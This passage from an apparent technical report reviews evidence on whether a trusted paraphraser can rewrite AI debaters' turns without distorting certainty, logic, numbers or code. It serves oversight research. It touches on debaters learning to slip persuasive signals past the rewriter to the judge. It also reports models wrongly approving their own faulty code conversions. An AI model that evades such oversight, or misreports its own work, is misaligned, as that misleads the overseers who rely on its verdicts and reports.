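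Next, 147 crowdworkers compared the editors' versions with the ones GPT-4 wrote when prompted to make minimal changes, without knowing which was which. They chose GPT-4's version as more neutral about 70% of the time and as more fluent 61% of the time. They judged that about 41% of GPT-4's versions and 40% of the editors' removed more information than neutrality required.

Some of GPT-4's changes affected how certain a statement sounded. One passage said that people in Java rarely use a language, "especially because" they think it is out of date. An editor removed "unfortunately" and kept the reason unchanged. One GPT-4 version changed it to "possibly because", and another replaced the reason with "reflecting changes in linguistic preferences". Editors could also distort certainty. Where an article said a clinic "can treat" many conditions, an editor wrote "treats", while one GPT-4 version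 had "claims to treat".

Ashkinaze and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 mostly added needless words, not new facts, and that it sometimes applied the neutrality policy more thoroughly than the editors had. In one of their examples, GPT-4 removed "gimmick" from a passage about a wrestler. But in professional wrestling, a gimmick is a performer's character, so a specialist might have seen nothing to neutralise.

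### Later tests of neutral rewriting

No one seems to have repeated the comparison with newer models. In the closest later test, Sun, Xu and Li (*Beyond Similarity*, 2026) had two models rewrite 107 passages that Wikipedia editors had disputed. A language model scored the results, and two people checked 40 of them.

| Model | Rules in the prompt | Neutrality problems fixed | Content preserved (out of 5) |
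|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | None | 32.7% | 4.70 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Only those that apply | 68.2% | 4.13 |
| Qwen3-30B | None | 6.5% | 4.94 |
| Qwen3-30B | Only those that apply | 64.5% | 3.70 |

When given the relevant rules, both models fixed many more problems but preserved less content. Without rules, Qwen3 fixed almost nothing and seems to have left most passages nearly unchanged. With them, it fixed most of the passages, yet its average over four quality scores rose only from 3.58 to 3.71.

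A classifier for neutral style can also miss large differences between rewrites. In *TSM-BENCH*, Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini neutralise Wikipedia sentences. The classifier rated about 90% of the rewrites as neutral when the prompt was a bare instruction, and 91% when it included detailed instructions and five examples. But the longer prompt brought the wording much closer to the human editors', raising BLEU from 0.34 to 0.55. Developers who tuned a paraphraser on the classifier's score alone would have little reason to prefer the longer prompt.

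### Why readers' approval is not evidence of fidelity

Asking readers whether a paraphraser's versions seem neutral and well written is not enough to test it. In the Wikipedia experiment, readers preferred GPT-4's versions even though it had made many changes that the policy did not call for. Those readers could at least see the original, which a debate judge never sees.

Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that readers liked GPT-4's text partly because its developers trained it on human ratings to write text people like. If so, readers' approval is an especially poor test for this protocol, which is meant to stop pleasing text from deciding the verdict.

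In *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback* (2024), Ziegenbein and colleagues trained a model to make whole arguments more appropriate, rewarding it for both appropriateness and similarity to the original. This is probably the style transfer task closest to rewriting a debate turn. Pauli and colleagues analysed human ratings of such rewrites and found no detectable correlation between fluency and content preservation (−0.015), though fluency did correlate with appropriateness (0.67). Readers can therefore tell almost nothing about whether a rewritten argument still makes the same points from how smooth and reasonable it sounds.

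People who know Wikipedia's rules well may be harder to please than crowdworkers. Editors interviewed for *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) said that models' text often broke the site's policies, including its neutrality policy, and that they revised it heavily before using it. But they were discussing AI-written text in general and had not done a blind comparison of neutral rewrites.

### From single sentences to debates

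Most of these benchmarks score short passages in isolation. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025) points out that style measures designed for isolated sentences miss a longer text's structure and its references to earlier passages. Debates depend on both. If a paraphraser changes "load" to "weight" in one turn and to "stress" in the next, each sentence may pass a check on its own, but the second debater may appear to be answering a claim that nobody made.

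The benchmarks also score each rewrite alone, so they can't show whether a paraphraser uses the same scale of confidence for both opponents.

Finally, unlike debaters in training, the people who wrote the abusive comments and biased Wikipedia passages were not trying to get anything past a rewriter. Researchers could measure what debaters get through by adapting Krishna and colleagues' retrained classifier to the transcripts that Wells and colleagues published from six stages of training. They would paraphrase the critic's turns, then train a new classifier to distinguish turns from early in training from those produced later. If it succeeded, something the critic had learned would still be reaching the judge, and people could read the turns to find out whether it was a writing style or a kind of argument.

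## Measurements of certainty and meaning before and after rewriting

The bad rewrite of the footbridge argument dropped the words "probably" and "unless". Dropping "probably" makes a claim sound more certain, and dropping "unless" changes its logic. Researchers have measured the first kind of error in some detail, but there is less evidence on the second.

### Measuring how certain a text sounds

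Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, studied what they call certainty distortion, a change in how certain a text sounds after a rewrite that should have preserved its meaning. Let c(x) be the certainty that a text x expresses, from 0 to 1. For an original text x₀ and its rewrite x₁, the change is

δ = c(x₁) − c(x₀).

A model's certainty distortion on a set of texts is the share of rewrites for which δ is not zero. It splits into an upward part, the share with δ above zero, and a downward part, the share with δ below zero. The measure counts every shift the judge detects, however small.

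Nobody can observe c directly, so Belem and colleagues had a model, GPT-5.4 mini, compare the two texts. It wasn't told which was the original, and it chose from five answers ranging from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". The researchers asked twice, swapping the order of the texts. If the two answers favored different texts, they counted the pair as unchanged. This happened for 7% to 18% of the scientific texts, depending on the model and the task.

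To validate this judge, 129 people each compared 20 pairs, covering 240 of the pairs in total. They often disagreed, with agreement of only about 0.25 out of a possible 1. GPT-5.4 mini's answers correlated at 0.47 with the average human answer, while the typical person's answers correlated at 0.34 with the average of everyone else's. The model is therefore better than a single reader at predicting how readers in general will react, but readers would disagree about many of the shifts it detects.

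Older classifiers, which score one text at a time, did worse. Belem and colleagues raised or lowered the certainty of sentences and tested the classifiers on the results. The classifiers detected decreases in certainty but missed most increases, because they already gave ordinary scientific sentences nearly the top score. One classifier gave 0.997 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" something and 0.999 to a version in which they "strongly support" it. A developer who checked a paraphraser with such a classifier would miss many increases in certainty.

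GPT-5.4 mini has the opposite fault of sometimes reporting a shift in certainty where there is none. In a preliminary test on 100 pairs that were meant to be equally certain, it reported a shift in 13, nine of them upward. The final prompt was different, so the false alarm rate may also be different.

### What one paraphrase does

The texts were 397 single-sentence scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. Half of the X-ray sentences came from a group chosen for its uncertain language. Five models paraphrased each sentence. They also rewrote the scientific findings as a *New York Times* journalist might, and the X-ray sentences in simpler language for patients.

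| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

Paraphrasing, the task closest to applying a neutral house style, changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of the scientific findings. If the judge wrongly flagged 13% of unchanged pairs and caught every real shift, the true range would still be about 28% to 59%. In one example, the original sentence said that workplace culture and peer influence "appears to be" a significant factor in antibiotic prescribing, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote it to say that prescribing "is heavily influenced" by them.

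Most of the shifts were slight. Belem and colleagues report that the judge found clear shifts in 4.3% to 15.6% of rewrites in news rewriting, the task with the most distortion.

Belem and colleagues suggest that models distort radiology text less than scientific claims because they have no prior knowledge of a particular patient, whereas a scientific claim may resemble sentences they saw in training. A simpler explanation is that the prompts differed. The prompt for scientific paraphrases told the model to avoid copying phrases from the source, which pushes it to replace words like "may" or "suggests". The radiology prompt had no such rule. A debate paraphraser wouldn't need the rule either, so it could copy hedges verbatim.

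### Which way the errors run

Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. On the scientific texts, the exceptions were GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B, which raised and lowered it about equally often. On radiology, GPT-5.4 nano raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it, while Llama lowered it more often.

Llama's exception may depend on the judge. When Belem and colleagues repeated the measurement with one of the older classifiers, Llama's radiology paraphrases were more certain than the originals in 11.8% of cases and less certain in 1.2%. Measured distortion was lower overall with this classifier, at 25% to 36% for scientific paraphrases and 6% to 13% for radiology, but most models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it.

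Belem and colleagues compared equal numbers of tentative and confident sentences, because a tentative sentence has more room to become certain. On the scientific texts, every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the most tentative sentences, and the models lowered the certainty of 20% to 50% of the most confident ones. In a debate, this would make a careful debater and a bold one sound closer in certainty. The paraphraser would overstate the careful debater's claims more often than it would tone down the bold debater's.

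Belem and colleagues tested several possible causes of the shifts in certainty, including that a model strengthens claims it believes and weakens those it doubts. They asked the models for their opinion of each scientific claim and found no meaningful correlation with the direction of the shift (about −0.1). A paraphraser's errors of certainty therefore probably do not favour the debater it agrees with, although the paraphraser could still favour that debater in other ways.

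Shortening explains part of the increase in certainty, since hedges take up words. But several models still raised certainty in 45% to 55% of the news rewrites that were within one word of the original's length. So a rule that fixes the length of each turn would not prevent the problem.

Larger models did not reliably distort less. In news rewriting, distortion fell from 74.8% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% with Claude Opus 4.7, but GPT-5.4 (46.1%) did no better than GPT-5.4 nano (44.3%). In radiology paraphrasing, the mid-sized GPT-5.4 mini had the lowest rate, 11.1%. That model was also the judge, but the older classifier ranked the three GPT models in the same order. This is mildly encouraging for a protocol that prefers a weaker paraphraser, because a small model may distort little more than a large one.

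Belem and colleagues also tried greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next word instead of sampling. This increased distortion by 9% to 20%, mostly upward. A developer might well choose greedy decoding for a paraphraser to make its output repeatable, and unintentionally increase distortion.

### Asking the model to preserve certainty

The simplest remedy is to tell the model what to keep. Belem and colleagues added instructions to the prompts for the scientific texts, first to preserve the meaning, then not to hallucinate, and then to preserve the degree of certainty. With all three, average distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% in paraphrasing and from 64.3% to 41.9% in news rewriting.

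The first two instructions reduced upward and downward shifts in certainty about equally, so the bias remained. The third, which asked for the same degree of certainty as the original, brought the two directions close to balance, but about 40% of the rewrites still differed from their originals in certainty.

Changes in certainty that average out across hundreds of sentences can still mislead a judge reading one debate. If the paraphraser turns one side's "probably" into "possibly" and the other side's "possibly" into "probably", the errors cancel out in the average, but the judge will think the wrong side is more confident. Belem and colleagues suggest comparing each rewrite with its source and rejecting those that change the level of certainty, or training models to avoid such changes.

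### What builds up when models rewrite their own rewrites

Belem and colleagues also had each model paraphrase its own paraphrase, up to five times, and compared every version with the original. On the scientific texts, nearly all the distortion appeared in the first paraphrase. On the radiology texts, distortion kept growing, but only towards greater certainty. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of the sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

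In one sequence, the wording changed from "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) to effusions that "may be present" and finally "are present". Each change was small enough to pass as a synonym. The radiology texts contained about three times as many hedges per hundred words as the scientific ones, which gave the models more hedging to remove, though Belem and colleagues did not establish that this was the cause.

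*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested much longer chains, in which three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, working alone or taking turns, rephrased 30 news articles 100 times in succession. The wording quickly diverged from the original. The number of preserved facts fell more steadily and was still falling at the end. Chains that mixed all three models lost the most facts.

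Their main experiments used translation, which distorts meaning more. One chain between English and Thai began with a story about a lorry driver who was fined because slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a car. By the tenth round, a bus was fined instead, and by the fiftieth, the bus was receiving compensation.

When text was repeatedly translated between English and French, a low sampling temperature, which makes a model's output less random, helped preserve the facts. At a temperature near zero, factual accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady, while at the highest setting it kept falling. Belem and colleagues found the opposite for certainty, which was preserved less well when randomness was removed. The two teams used different models and tasks, but a developer who tuned a paraphraser only for factual accuracy could end up with one that overstates certainty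 more.

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase sentences 15 times in a row and found that each new version came to resemble the one two steps before it. Switching between models or prompts did not break the cycle. Stable wording does not guarantee that the original meaning has survived, since a model can cycle around a version that has already lost its hedge.

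Rephrasing medical records also preserved the general message better than the details. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) used a model to rephrase clinical notes five times over. Software trained on the rephrased notes predicted hospital readmissions about as well as before, but became steadily worse at assigning diagnostic codes, which depend on fine detail.

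The type of damage also varies with the strength of the model. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) reports that when models edited documents repeatedly, deletions accounted for 70% to 73% of the damage done by two weaker models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but 22% to 27% of the damage done by Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which mostly altered content. If paraphrasing follows the same pattern, a weak trusted paraphraser will tend to leave points out and a strong one to change them. A debater can spot a missing point in its own argument more easily than a changed one.

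In the basic protocol each turn passes through the paraphraser once, so chains of rewrites matter only in two situations. The first is when a rewrite fails its check and the paraphraser revises the failed draft, rather than returning to the original turn as it should. The second is when debaters see only the rewrites. If Side A makes a claim in its first turn and both sides restate it in every later turn, a debate with three turns per side sends the claim through the paraphraser six times. Showing debaters the original turns shortens the chain, which is another reason to do so.

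### Losing the logic of an argument

A rewrite can keep every fact and the same level of confidence and still break the argument, because small words hold the facts together. These invented examples show how little has to change:

| Link | Original | Rewrite | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | If the seal held, the sample is clean. | The seal held and the sample is clean. | A supposition becomes a fact |
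| Quantifier | Most of the welds passed. | The welds passed. | "Most" now reads as "all" |
| Negation | The test does not show that the cable is weak. | The test shows that the cable is not weak. | Missing evidence becomes evidence |
| Scope | Trained divers can use the tunnel. | People can use the tunnel. | The claim covers a wider group |
| Exception | Every bolt except the two at the anchor is new. | The bolts are new. | The exception disappears |

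Replacing even one noun can change whether a conclusion follows. *LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly deduced "I own a car" from the premise "My car has four wheels". When the premise became "My vehicle has four wheels", the conclusion no longer followed, since the vehicle might be a quad bike, and the model correctly answered "Unknown".

Many readers would call "vehicle" a fair paraphrase of "car". The annotation rules in *JUDGEBERT* (2025), a study of simplified legal text, count switching back and forth between "automobile" and "vehicle" as a consistency error, but not replacing "automobile" with "vehicle" throughout. In Zhou and colleagues' example, using "vehicle" in both sentences would also have kept the deduction valid, but it would have changed the conclusion to a different claim, "I own a vehicle".

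A broader word can make a claim weaker or stronger, depending on the rest of the sentence. "I own a vehicle" is a weaker claim than "I own a car". But "every vehicle needs a permit" is a stronger claim than "every car needs a permit", and "no vehicle passed" is stronger than "no car passed". A house style of plain, general words will therefore weaken some claims and strengthen others, and the paraphraser has to work out which in each case.

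*LexFlip* (2026) points out that in French legal text, replacing *doit* (must) with *peut* (may) turns a duty into a choice without changing the rest of the sentence. In a debate about whether a regulator broke the law, that substitution could decide the verdict.

### How often rewriting breaks these links

There seems to be no published count of how often ordinary paraphrasing breaks the conditionals, negations and exceptions in an argument. The available figures come from tasks that are easier or harder than paraphrasing an argument.

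To avoid problems like the one with "vehicle", Zhou and colleagues first rewrote each statement as a logical formula, changed the formula by a rule that preserves its meaning, and then had a model translate the result back into English. They sampled 360 cases in which this rewording had changed another model's answer. A model screened the cases, and people checked the 54 it flagged. They found that four, about 1% of the sample, had changed in meaning. This task is easier than paraphrasing a debate because the translating model had an exact formula to follow, while a debate paraphraser has only the debater's prose.

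The LGMT software translates only the statements that have changed, because redoing the whole case could alter the others (*LGMT*, 2026). For the same reason, when one sentence of a rewritten turn fails its check, the paraphraser should redo only that sentence.

Translating mathematics between neighbouring fields is the harder task. *Objects Without Morphisms* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) asked seven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to restate results in the vocabulary of another field. For example, every vector space has a basis, a set of building blocks from which all its elements can be made. Modules are more general, and some have no basis. A model that restates the result for modules has to add the condition that makes a module a vector space. The original sentence omits this condition because the term "vector space" already includes it.

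When the models rewrote claims in the more general vocabulary, they made 60.6% too broad and none too narrow. Claude Opus 5 did best but still made 46.7% too broad. In the other direction, the models made 28.3% too narrow and 0.3% too broad. In nearly all the rewrites into the general vocabulary, the original and rewritten claims matched for the objects that both covered, so a reader who tested the new version on familiar cases would find nothing wrong.

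Claude Opus 5 kept the scope in six of the 12 cases where dropping the condition would make the statement false, but in only one of the eight where the broader statement would still be true, though about other things. The second kind of change is harder to correct through debate, because an opponent may refute a false claim but cannot refute a true one, even if it is broader than the debater's claim. The broader claim may also support a conclusion that the original did not.

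Telling Claude Opus 5 to state every necessary condition raised the number of rewrites that stated the condition from 8 to 33 out of 37. But the model also stated the condition more often where the new vocabulary made it redundant, and its rewrites became more than three times as long. Like Belem and colleagues' instruction about certainty, this instruction changed how often the models made each kind of error without making them good at identifying which sentences needed care.

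In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts and looked for three ways of broadening a result. The most common was dropping the quantifier, so that a finding about some patients becomes one about patients in general. The other two were changing the past tense to the present and turning a finding into a recommendation.

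Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. When ChatGPT-4o summarized them, 65 of the summaries contained one with a plain prompt, and 80 did with a prompt that told it to avoid inaccuracies. Summaries by the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. For full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by human experts. These rates are probably too high for a paraphraser that can keep the full length, because a summary has to leave things out. They are more relevant if the house style caps the length of a turn.

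Changes of scope are hard to catch because they look just like good paraphrases. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that could detect when one line of reasoning had replaced another but could not detect a change of scope, because the verdict and the cited evidence stay the same and only the wording differs.

### When the logic survives and the verdict changes anyway

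Even a paraphrase that preserves an argument's logic could affect a model judge's verdict. Zhou and colleagues gave six models pairs of logically equivalent reasoning problems, and the models contradicted themselves in 20.8% to 29.4% of pairs. Rewording the conclusion produced the highest contradiction rate (33.8%), and rearranging the premises the lowest (16.3%).

Some of their changes, such as adding "or five times five equals one" to a conclusion, were stranger than anything a house style would produce. Reordering or merging premises is more realistic, and a paraphraser that puts the conclusion first reorders the argument in this way. Overseers therefore have a reason to apply one fixed sentence order to both sides and, when a verdict changes after rewriting, to be cautious about attributing the change to lost meaning.

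*How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) found the same difficulty with models that check scientific claims. Rewriting a claim changed their answers, even after a filter removed rewrites that it had marked as changing the meaning. The filter may have missed some, since even human annotators often disagreed about which rewrites kept the meaning.

### A debate of three turns a side

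Suppose each side in a debate has three turns and makes five claims per turn, so the judge reads 30 rewritten claims, and the verdict depends on three of them. The table applies three of Belem and colleagues' rates to this debate, assuming the claims are independent.

| Rate used | Where it comes from | Claims that shift, out of 30 | Chance that a decisive claim shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | Clear shifts only, news rewriting, best model | about 1 | 12% |
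| 15.0% | Any shift, whole scientific abstracts, best model | 4 or 5 | 39% |
| 40.1% | Any shift, single scientific sentences, with all three instructions | 12 | 79% |

In the earlier worked example, a paraphraser stopped being worthwhile once it garbled the decisive point in about 16% of debates. A shift from "probably" to "very likely" seldom garbles a point so badly that the judge can only guess. But at the highest rate of such shifts, the benefit would disappear if that happened in about one in five affected debates. At the middle rate it would take about two in five, and at the lowest rate the paraphraser would be worthwhile even if every shift ruined the debate. The estimate therefore depends mostly on whether slight shifts matter to judges, and the low agreement among Belem and colleagues' annotators suggests that people often don't notice them.

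The middle rate, for whole abstracts, is probably the closest to debate, because a turn is a passage, not a single sentence. When the five models paraphrased or summarised abstracts, 15.0% to 24.8% of the matched claims shifted, and upward shifts were 3 to 11 times as common as downward ones. For whole radiology reports, the rate was 2% to 5%. But Belem and colleagues have not yet checked their judge against human judgments on longer texts, and half of the tasks on abstracts involved summarising.

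Several of the other figures may not carry over either. The 40.1% comes from prompts that discouraged copying. A house style that treated hedges as protected spans might do much better, provided the paraphraser kept each hedge attached to the right claim. The growth in certainty over five paraphrases applies only if claims pass through the paraphraser repeatedly, and the 60.6% for mathematics only if the house style replaces technical terms with more general ones. As in the style transfer benchmarks, the original writers were not trying to exploit the rewriter.

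## Tests on formulas, code, numbers and quotations

Formulas, code, numbers and quotations leave less room for paraphrase than ordinary prose. Changing "<" to ">" in a formula, or 15 mg to 150 mg in a dose, produces a different claim. These passages are also easier to check, because a program can compare a formula with its original character by character, whereas deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing takes judgment. The protocol therefore treats all four as protected spans.

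### Replacing protected spans with placeholders

In the placeholder method, a program rather than the paraphraser copies the protected spans, so the paraphraser can't miscopy them.

1. The program finds the spans by looking for digits, quotation marks, code markers and the symbols that enclose formulas in LaTeX, the standard typesetting language for mathematics.
2. It replaces each span with a numbered placeholder and stores the original text.
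3. The paraphraser rewrites the prose around the placeholders.
4. The program puts the stored text back.
5. It checks that each placeholder came back exactly once and that the restored spans match the originals. If not, the paraphraser tries again.

Here is an invented turn from a debate about a water tank:

> The tank is laughably small. Its volume is V = πr²h, where r is the radius and h is the height. With r = 2 m and h = 3 m it holds 37.7 m³, and the town needs 40 m³.

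The paraphraser receives this version:

> The tank is laughably small. Its volume is SPAN1, where SPAN2 is the radius and SPAN3 is the height. With SPAN4 and SPAN5 it holds SPAN6, and the town needs SPAN7.

The paraphraser should tone down the first sentence and keep the rest of the meaning. The check in step 5 catches only some of the mistakes it could make.

| Mistake | What the judge would read | Caught? |
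|---|---|---|
| Dropping SPAN7 | "it holds 37.7 m³, and the town needs more" | Yes |
| Changing a definition | "where r is the width" | No |
| Swapping SPAN6 and SPAN7 | "it holds 40 m³, and the town needs 37.7 m³" | No |

Changing the definition leaves every formula intact, but a tank 2 m wide has a radius of 1 m and holds only 9.4 m³, so the debater would seem to have miscalculated. The swap is worse because it makes the turn support the other side.

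Requiring the placeholders to stay in their original order would catch the swap, but it would also rule out a house style that puts the conclusion first. It may be better to protect the whole clause that gives a symbol or number its meaning, such as "where r is the radius" or "the town needs 40 m³". These clauses contain little style, so little is lost by leaving them unchanged.

Designers can also choose whether to show the paraphraser what the placeholders stand for. If it receives only SPAN6 and SPAN7, it cannot detect that swapping them reverses the argument. Showing it the original turn as well, while still requiring placeholders in its output, would probably prevent some swaps.

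### How accurately models copy

Placeholders are useful because models don't copy text perfectly. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked models to reproduce particular passages from longer documents word for word. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest of the three commercial models they tested, exactly copied 97.4% of code snippets, 77.2% of passages from scientific articles and 56.0% of contract clauses. Some errors were a single wrong character in the middle of a passage. In others, the model copied past the end or stopped too soon. One model, asked to copy a full laboratory procedure, stopped after the first sentence and left out what the researchers had done with the control cells.

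These figures probably overstate the risk for a paraphraser. The models had to find each passage and decide where it ended, which a program does in the protocol, and they also had to put the contract clauses into a data format. Training on examples of the contract task raised the small model Qwen3-8B from 16.3% to 96.5%, so an inability to copy probably didn't cause most of its earlier errors.

Language models can struggle with repetitive text even when they only have to copy it. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro copy long strings of two symbols and turn lists of simulated physics measurements into Python lists. All three failed on a substantial share of the inputs, and their accuracy often fell well below 50% on longer ones. The researchers suspect that a model finds its place by looking for earlier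 text that resembles what it has just written, so a repeated pattern can make it continue from the wrong place.

*Copying Under Repetition* (2026) likewise reports that leading models copy random strings accurately but fail on repetitive ones. Asked to copy 300 identical characters, Qwen3.5 sometimes wrote too many, sometimes too few, and once wrote nothing. Few debate turns contain such repetition, but a table of measurements or a matrix full of zeros might.

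The risk grows with length because small error rates compound, as *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) points out. If a model copies each number correctly 99.9% of the time, it has about a 37% chance of copying a list of 1,000 numbers without a mistake.

### Placeholders in practice

*LaTeXTrans* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the placeholder method to translating scientific papers. It replaces formulas, tables and figures with placeholders before a language model translates the text. A second model checks each passage and sends it back with an error report if something is wrong. When the system translated 100 English papers into Chinese, LaTeX could turn 97% of the translations into finished documents without manual repairs.

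Mathematics was the hardest subject. The Chinese versions of mathematics papers averaged 1.15 formatting errors each, compared with 0.18 for computer science papers. Human evaluators rated the formatting of 14 of the 20 mathematics papers as perfect and three as severely damaged. A paper can compile with a formula in the wrong sentence, so the 97% figure is weak evidence about whether formulas were swapped.

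Replacing the formulas with placeholders seems to have improved the translation of the prose too. GPT-4o's translations scored 67.2 on an automatic quality measure without placeholders and 74.5 with them.

Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, tested placeholders that stood for personal details such as names and account numbers. Two small models wrote summaries and reply letters from the masked documents, and a program then restored the details. The evaluation recorded one failure in 760 English answers, but inspection showed that this was an error in the evaluation. The models had altered 65 placeholders, but the program recognised and restored them all.

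That is an impressive result, but the test did not check whether each detail returned to the right place. It also did not count omitted placeholders as failures. Omitting a detail is often fine in a summary, but in a debate turn it could remove part of the argument. One model also invented 21 placeholders, which no program could fill because they corresponded to no original text.

Restoration was less reliable in Russian, where names change form with their grammatical role. At best, the program restored 94.7% of the name placeholders correctly, and most of its errors were surnames in the wrong form. English has fewer such problems, but if a paraphraser makes the noun in "one bolt" plural, the restored number may not fit the sentence.

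If the protocol instead shows the paraphraser the spans between tags, the prompt should tell it to keep the tags. Jon and Bojar (2026), in *CzechDocs*, had small models translate web pages that contained formatting tags. When asked only to translate, GPT-4.1 nano scored 25.4 out of 100 for overlap with a reference translation, tags included. When explicitly told to keep the tags, it scored 87.8. Removing the tags before translation and having a program put them back scored 89.0, but the translated words matched the reference less well.

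### Numbers and their units

Current models usually keep numbers intact. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026) used GPT-5 mini to translate 530 mathematics problems into 11 languages, and the translations kept at least 98.6% of the numbers in every language. They note that this measure does not detect changes to a problem's conditions or wording.

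In the whole collection, which also included safety tests and conversations, 1.2% of the translations passed the format checks but were still in English. Similarly, a paraphraser that returned a debater's turn unchanged, rhetoric included, would pass a check on protected spans. The checker therefore also has to confirm that the style has changed.

Small models have been less reliable with numbers, which matters because a trusted paraphraser may well be a small model. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models*, found error rates of up to 20% when an 8-billion-parameter Llama model translated figures with large units such as "million" and "billion" between Chinese and English.

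A number can also stay the same while its unit changes. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a Danish translation of a law question in which 200 acres of land became 200 hectares, an area about two and a half times as large. A program that compared only the digits would miss this error, so the protected span should include the unit.

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) used a check much like the one in the protocol. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash paraphrase mathematics questions while leaving all formulas unchanged, and a program repeated the request until the paraphrase contained the same numbers as the original. This catches lost or altered numbers, but it would pass a paraphrase that changed "3 red balls and 5 blue ones" to "5 red balls and 3 blue ones".

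A program that handles numbers can introduce errors. *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations* (Kaye, 2026) tested small models on converting dates, times and numbers between English and German conventions. The models scored an average of 50.3% by themselves. When a program extracted the values from their translations, converted them and put them back, the average fell to 26.9%. A debate paraphraser's program only has to restore the original text, which is much easier than converting it, but it still has to find every span correctly.

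Exact checks are valuable here because looser ones miss small changes. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* uses a separate program to compare documents of each type, so that changing 200 g of butter to 800 g in a recipe would count as a serious error. General measures of similarity, including a GPT-5.4 judge, accounted for at most 25% of the variation in those programs' scores.

### Code that looks right and behaves differently

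Running the original and rewritten versions of code and comparing the results is a stronger test than comparing their text. In *Articulate but Wrong*, Purnachandra Reddy, Lolla and Sanku (2026) asked 11 models to convert 60 short programs from Python 2 to Python 3 without changing what they did. Each model converted every program under three prompts, for 1,980 attempts in total. The researchers then ran the new versions and compared their output with what the originals should produce.

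| Type of program | Example | Attempts that changed behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Controls that needed no real conversion | Adding two numbers | 7.0% |
| Syntactic cases with one clear replacement | A renamed command | 12.7% |
| Cases designed to test meaning | Dividing whole numbers | 39.7% |

The 7.0% error rate on the controls is high for code that needed no changes, but two models made 40 of the 46 errors, and six models made none.

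Division caused many of the failures in the last group. In Python 2, 5/2 gives 2, but in Python 3 it gives 2.5. A model can therefore copy the expression exactly and still change the result, and comparing the text would show no difference. The same could happen in a debate if the paraphraser kept a code fragment but dropped the words "in Python 2" from the sentence before it.

Purnachandra Reddy and colleagues also asked each model whether its converted code behaved like the original. In the cases designed to test meaning, the models approved 83 of their 262 faulty conversions (31.7%). One model approved all of its errors, while several approved none. In some wrong approvals, the model correctly explained how division differs between the two versions of Python and then concluded that the code behaved the same.

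A reviewer who reads the code has to know the rule, notice that it applies and work out its effect, whereas running both versions on 5 and 2 produces two different answers. But tests reveal only differences that change the results for the inputs someone has tried. The comparison also has to be strict. When the researchers treated the whole number 2 and the decimal 2.0 as equal, the measured failure rate fell from 39.7% to about 26.7%.

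A debate paraphraser doesn't need to convert code, so a protocol that copies it unchanged should have lower rates than these. They are still a reason not to let the paraphraser tidy up code unless a program tests the result, as one did when Mahbub and Feng restyled solutions. Code can contain comments in ordinary language, where a debater could write "this fix is obviously correct". Comments should therefore stay outside the protected span so that the paraphraser can rewrite them.

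Some mathematics allows a similar test. *CombEval* (Zhou, Kuželka and colleagues, 2026) expresses counting problems as formal specifications that a solver can solve exactly. A checker could translate the original and rewritten versions of such a problem into this form and compare the solver's answers, although the translation might introduce errors.

### Verified quotations

Debate researchers had to handle quotations early on because many of their judges could not read the text being debated. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people debate questions about short stories that only the debaters had read. Each turn could include up to 250 characters of quotation. The judge saw these highlighted in yellow to mark them as the story's exact words, and a side panel listed them in story order. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with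 74% when they heard from a single expert who might be arguing for the wrong answer.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes similar debates between AI systems, with quotations labelled as verified or unverified, as in Anthropic's earlier experiments. With debate, human judges reached 88% accuracy and AI judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% for judges who saw only the question and possible answers. Neither set of experiments shows how much labelling quotations contributed, because the single experts could use verified quotations too.

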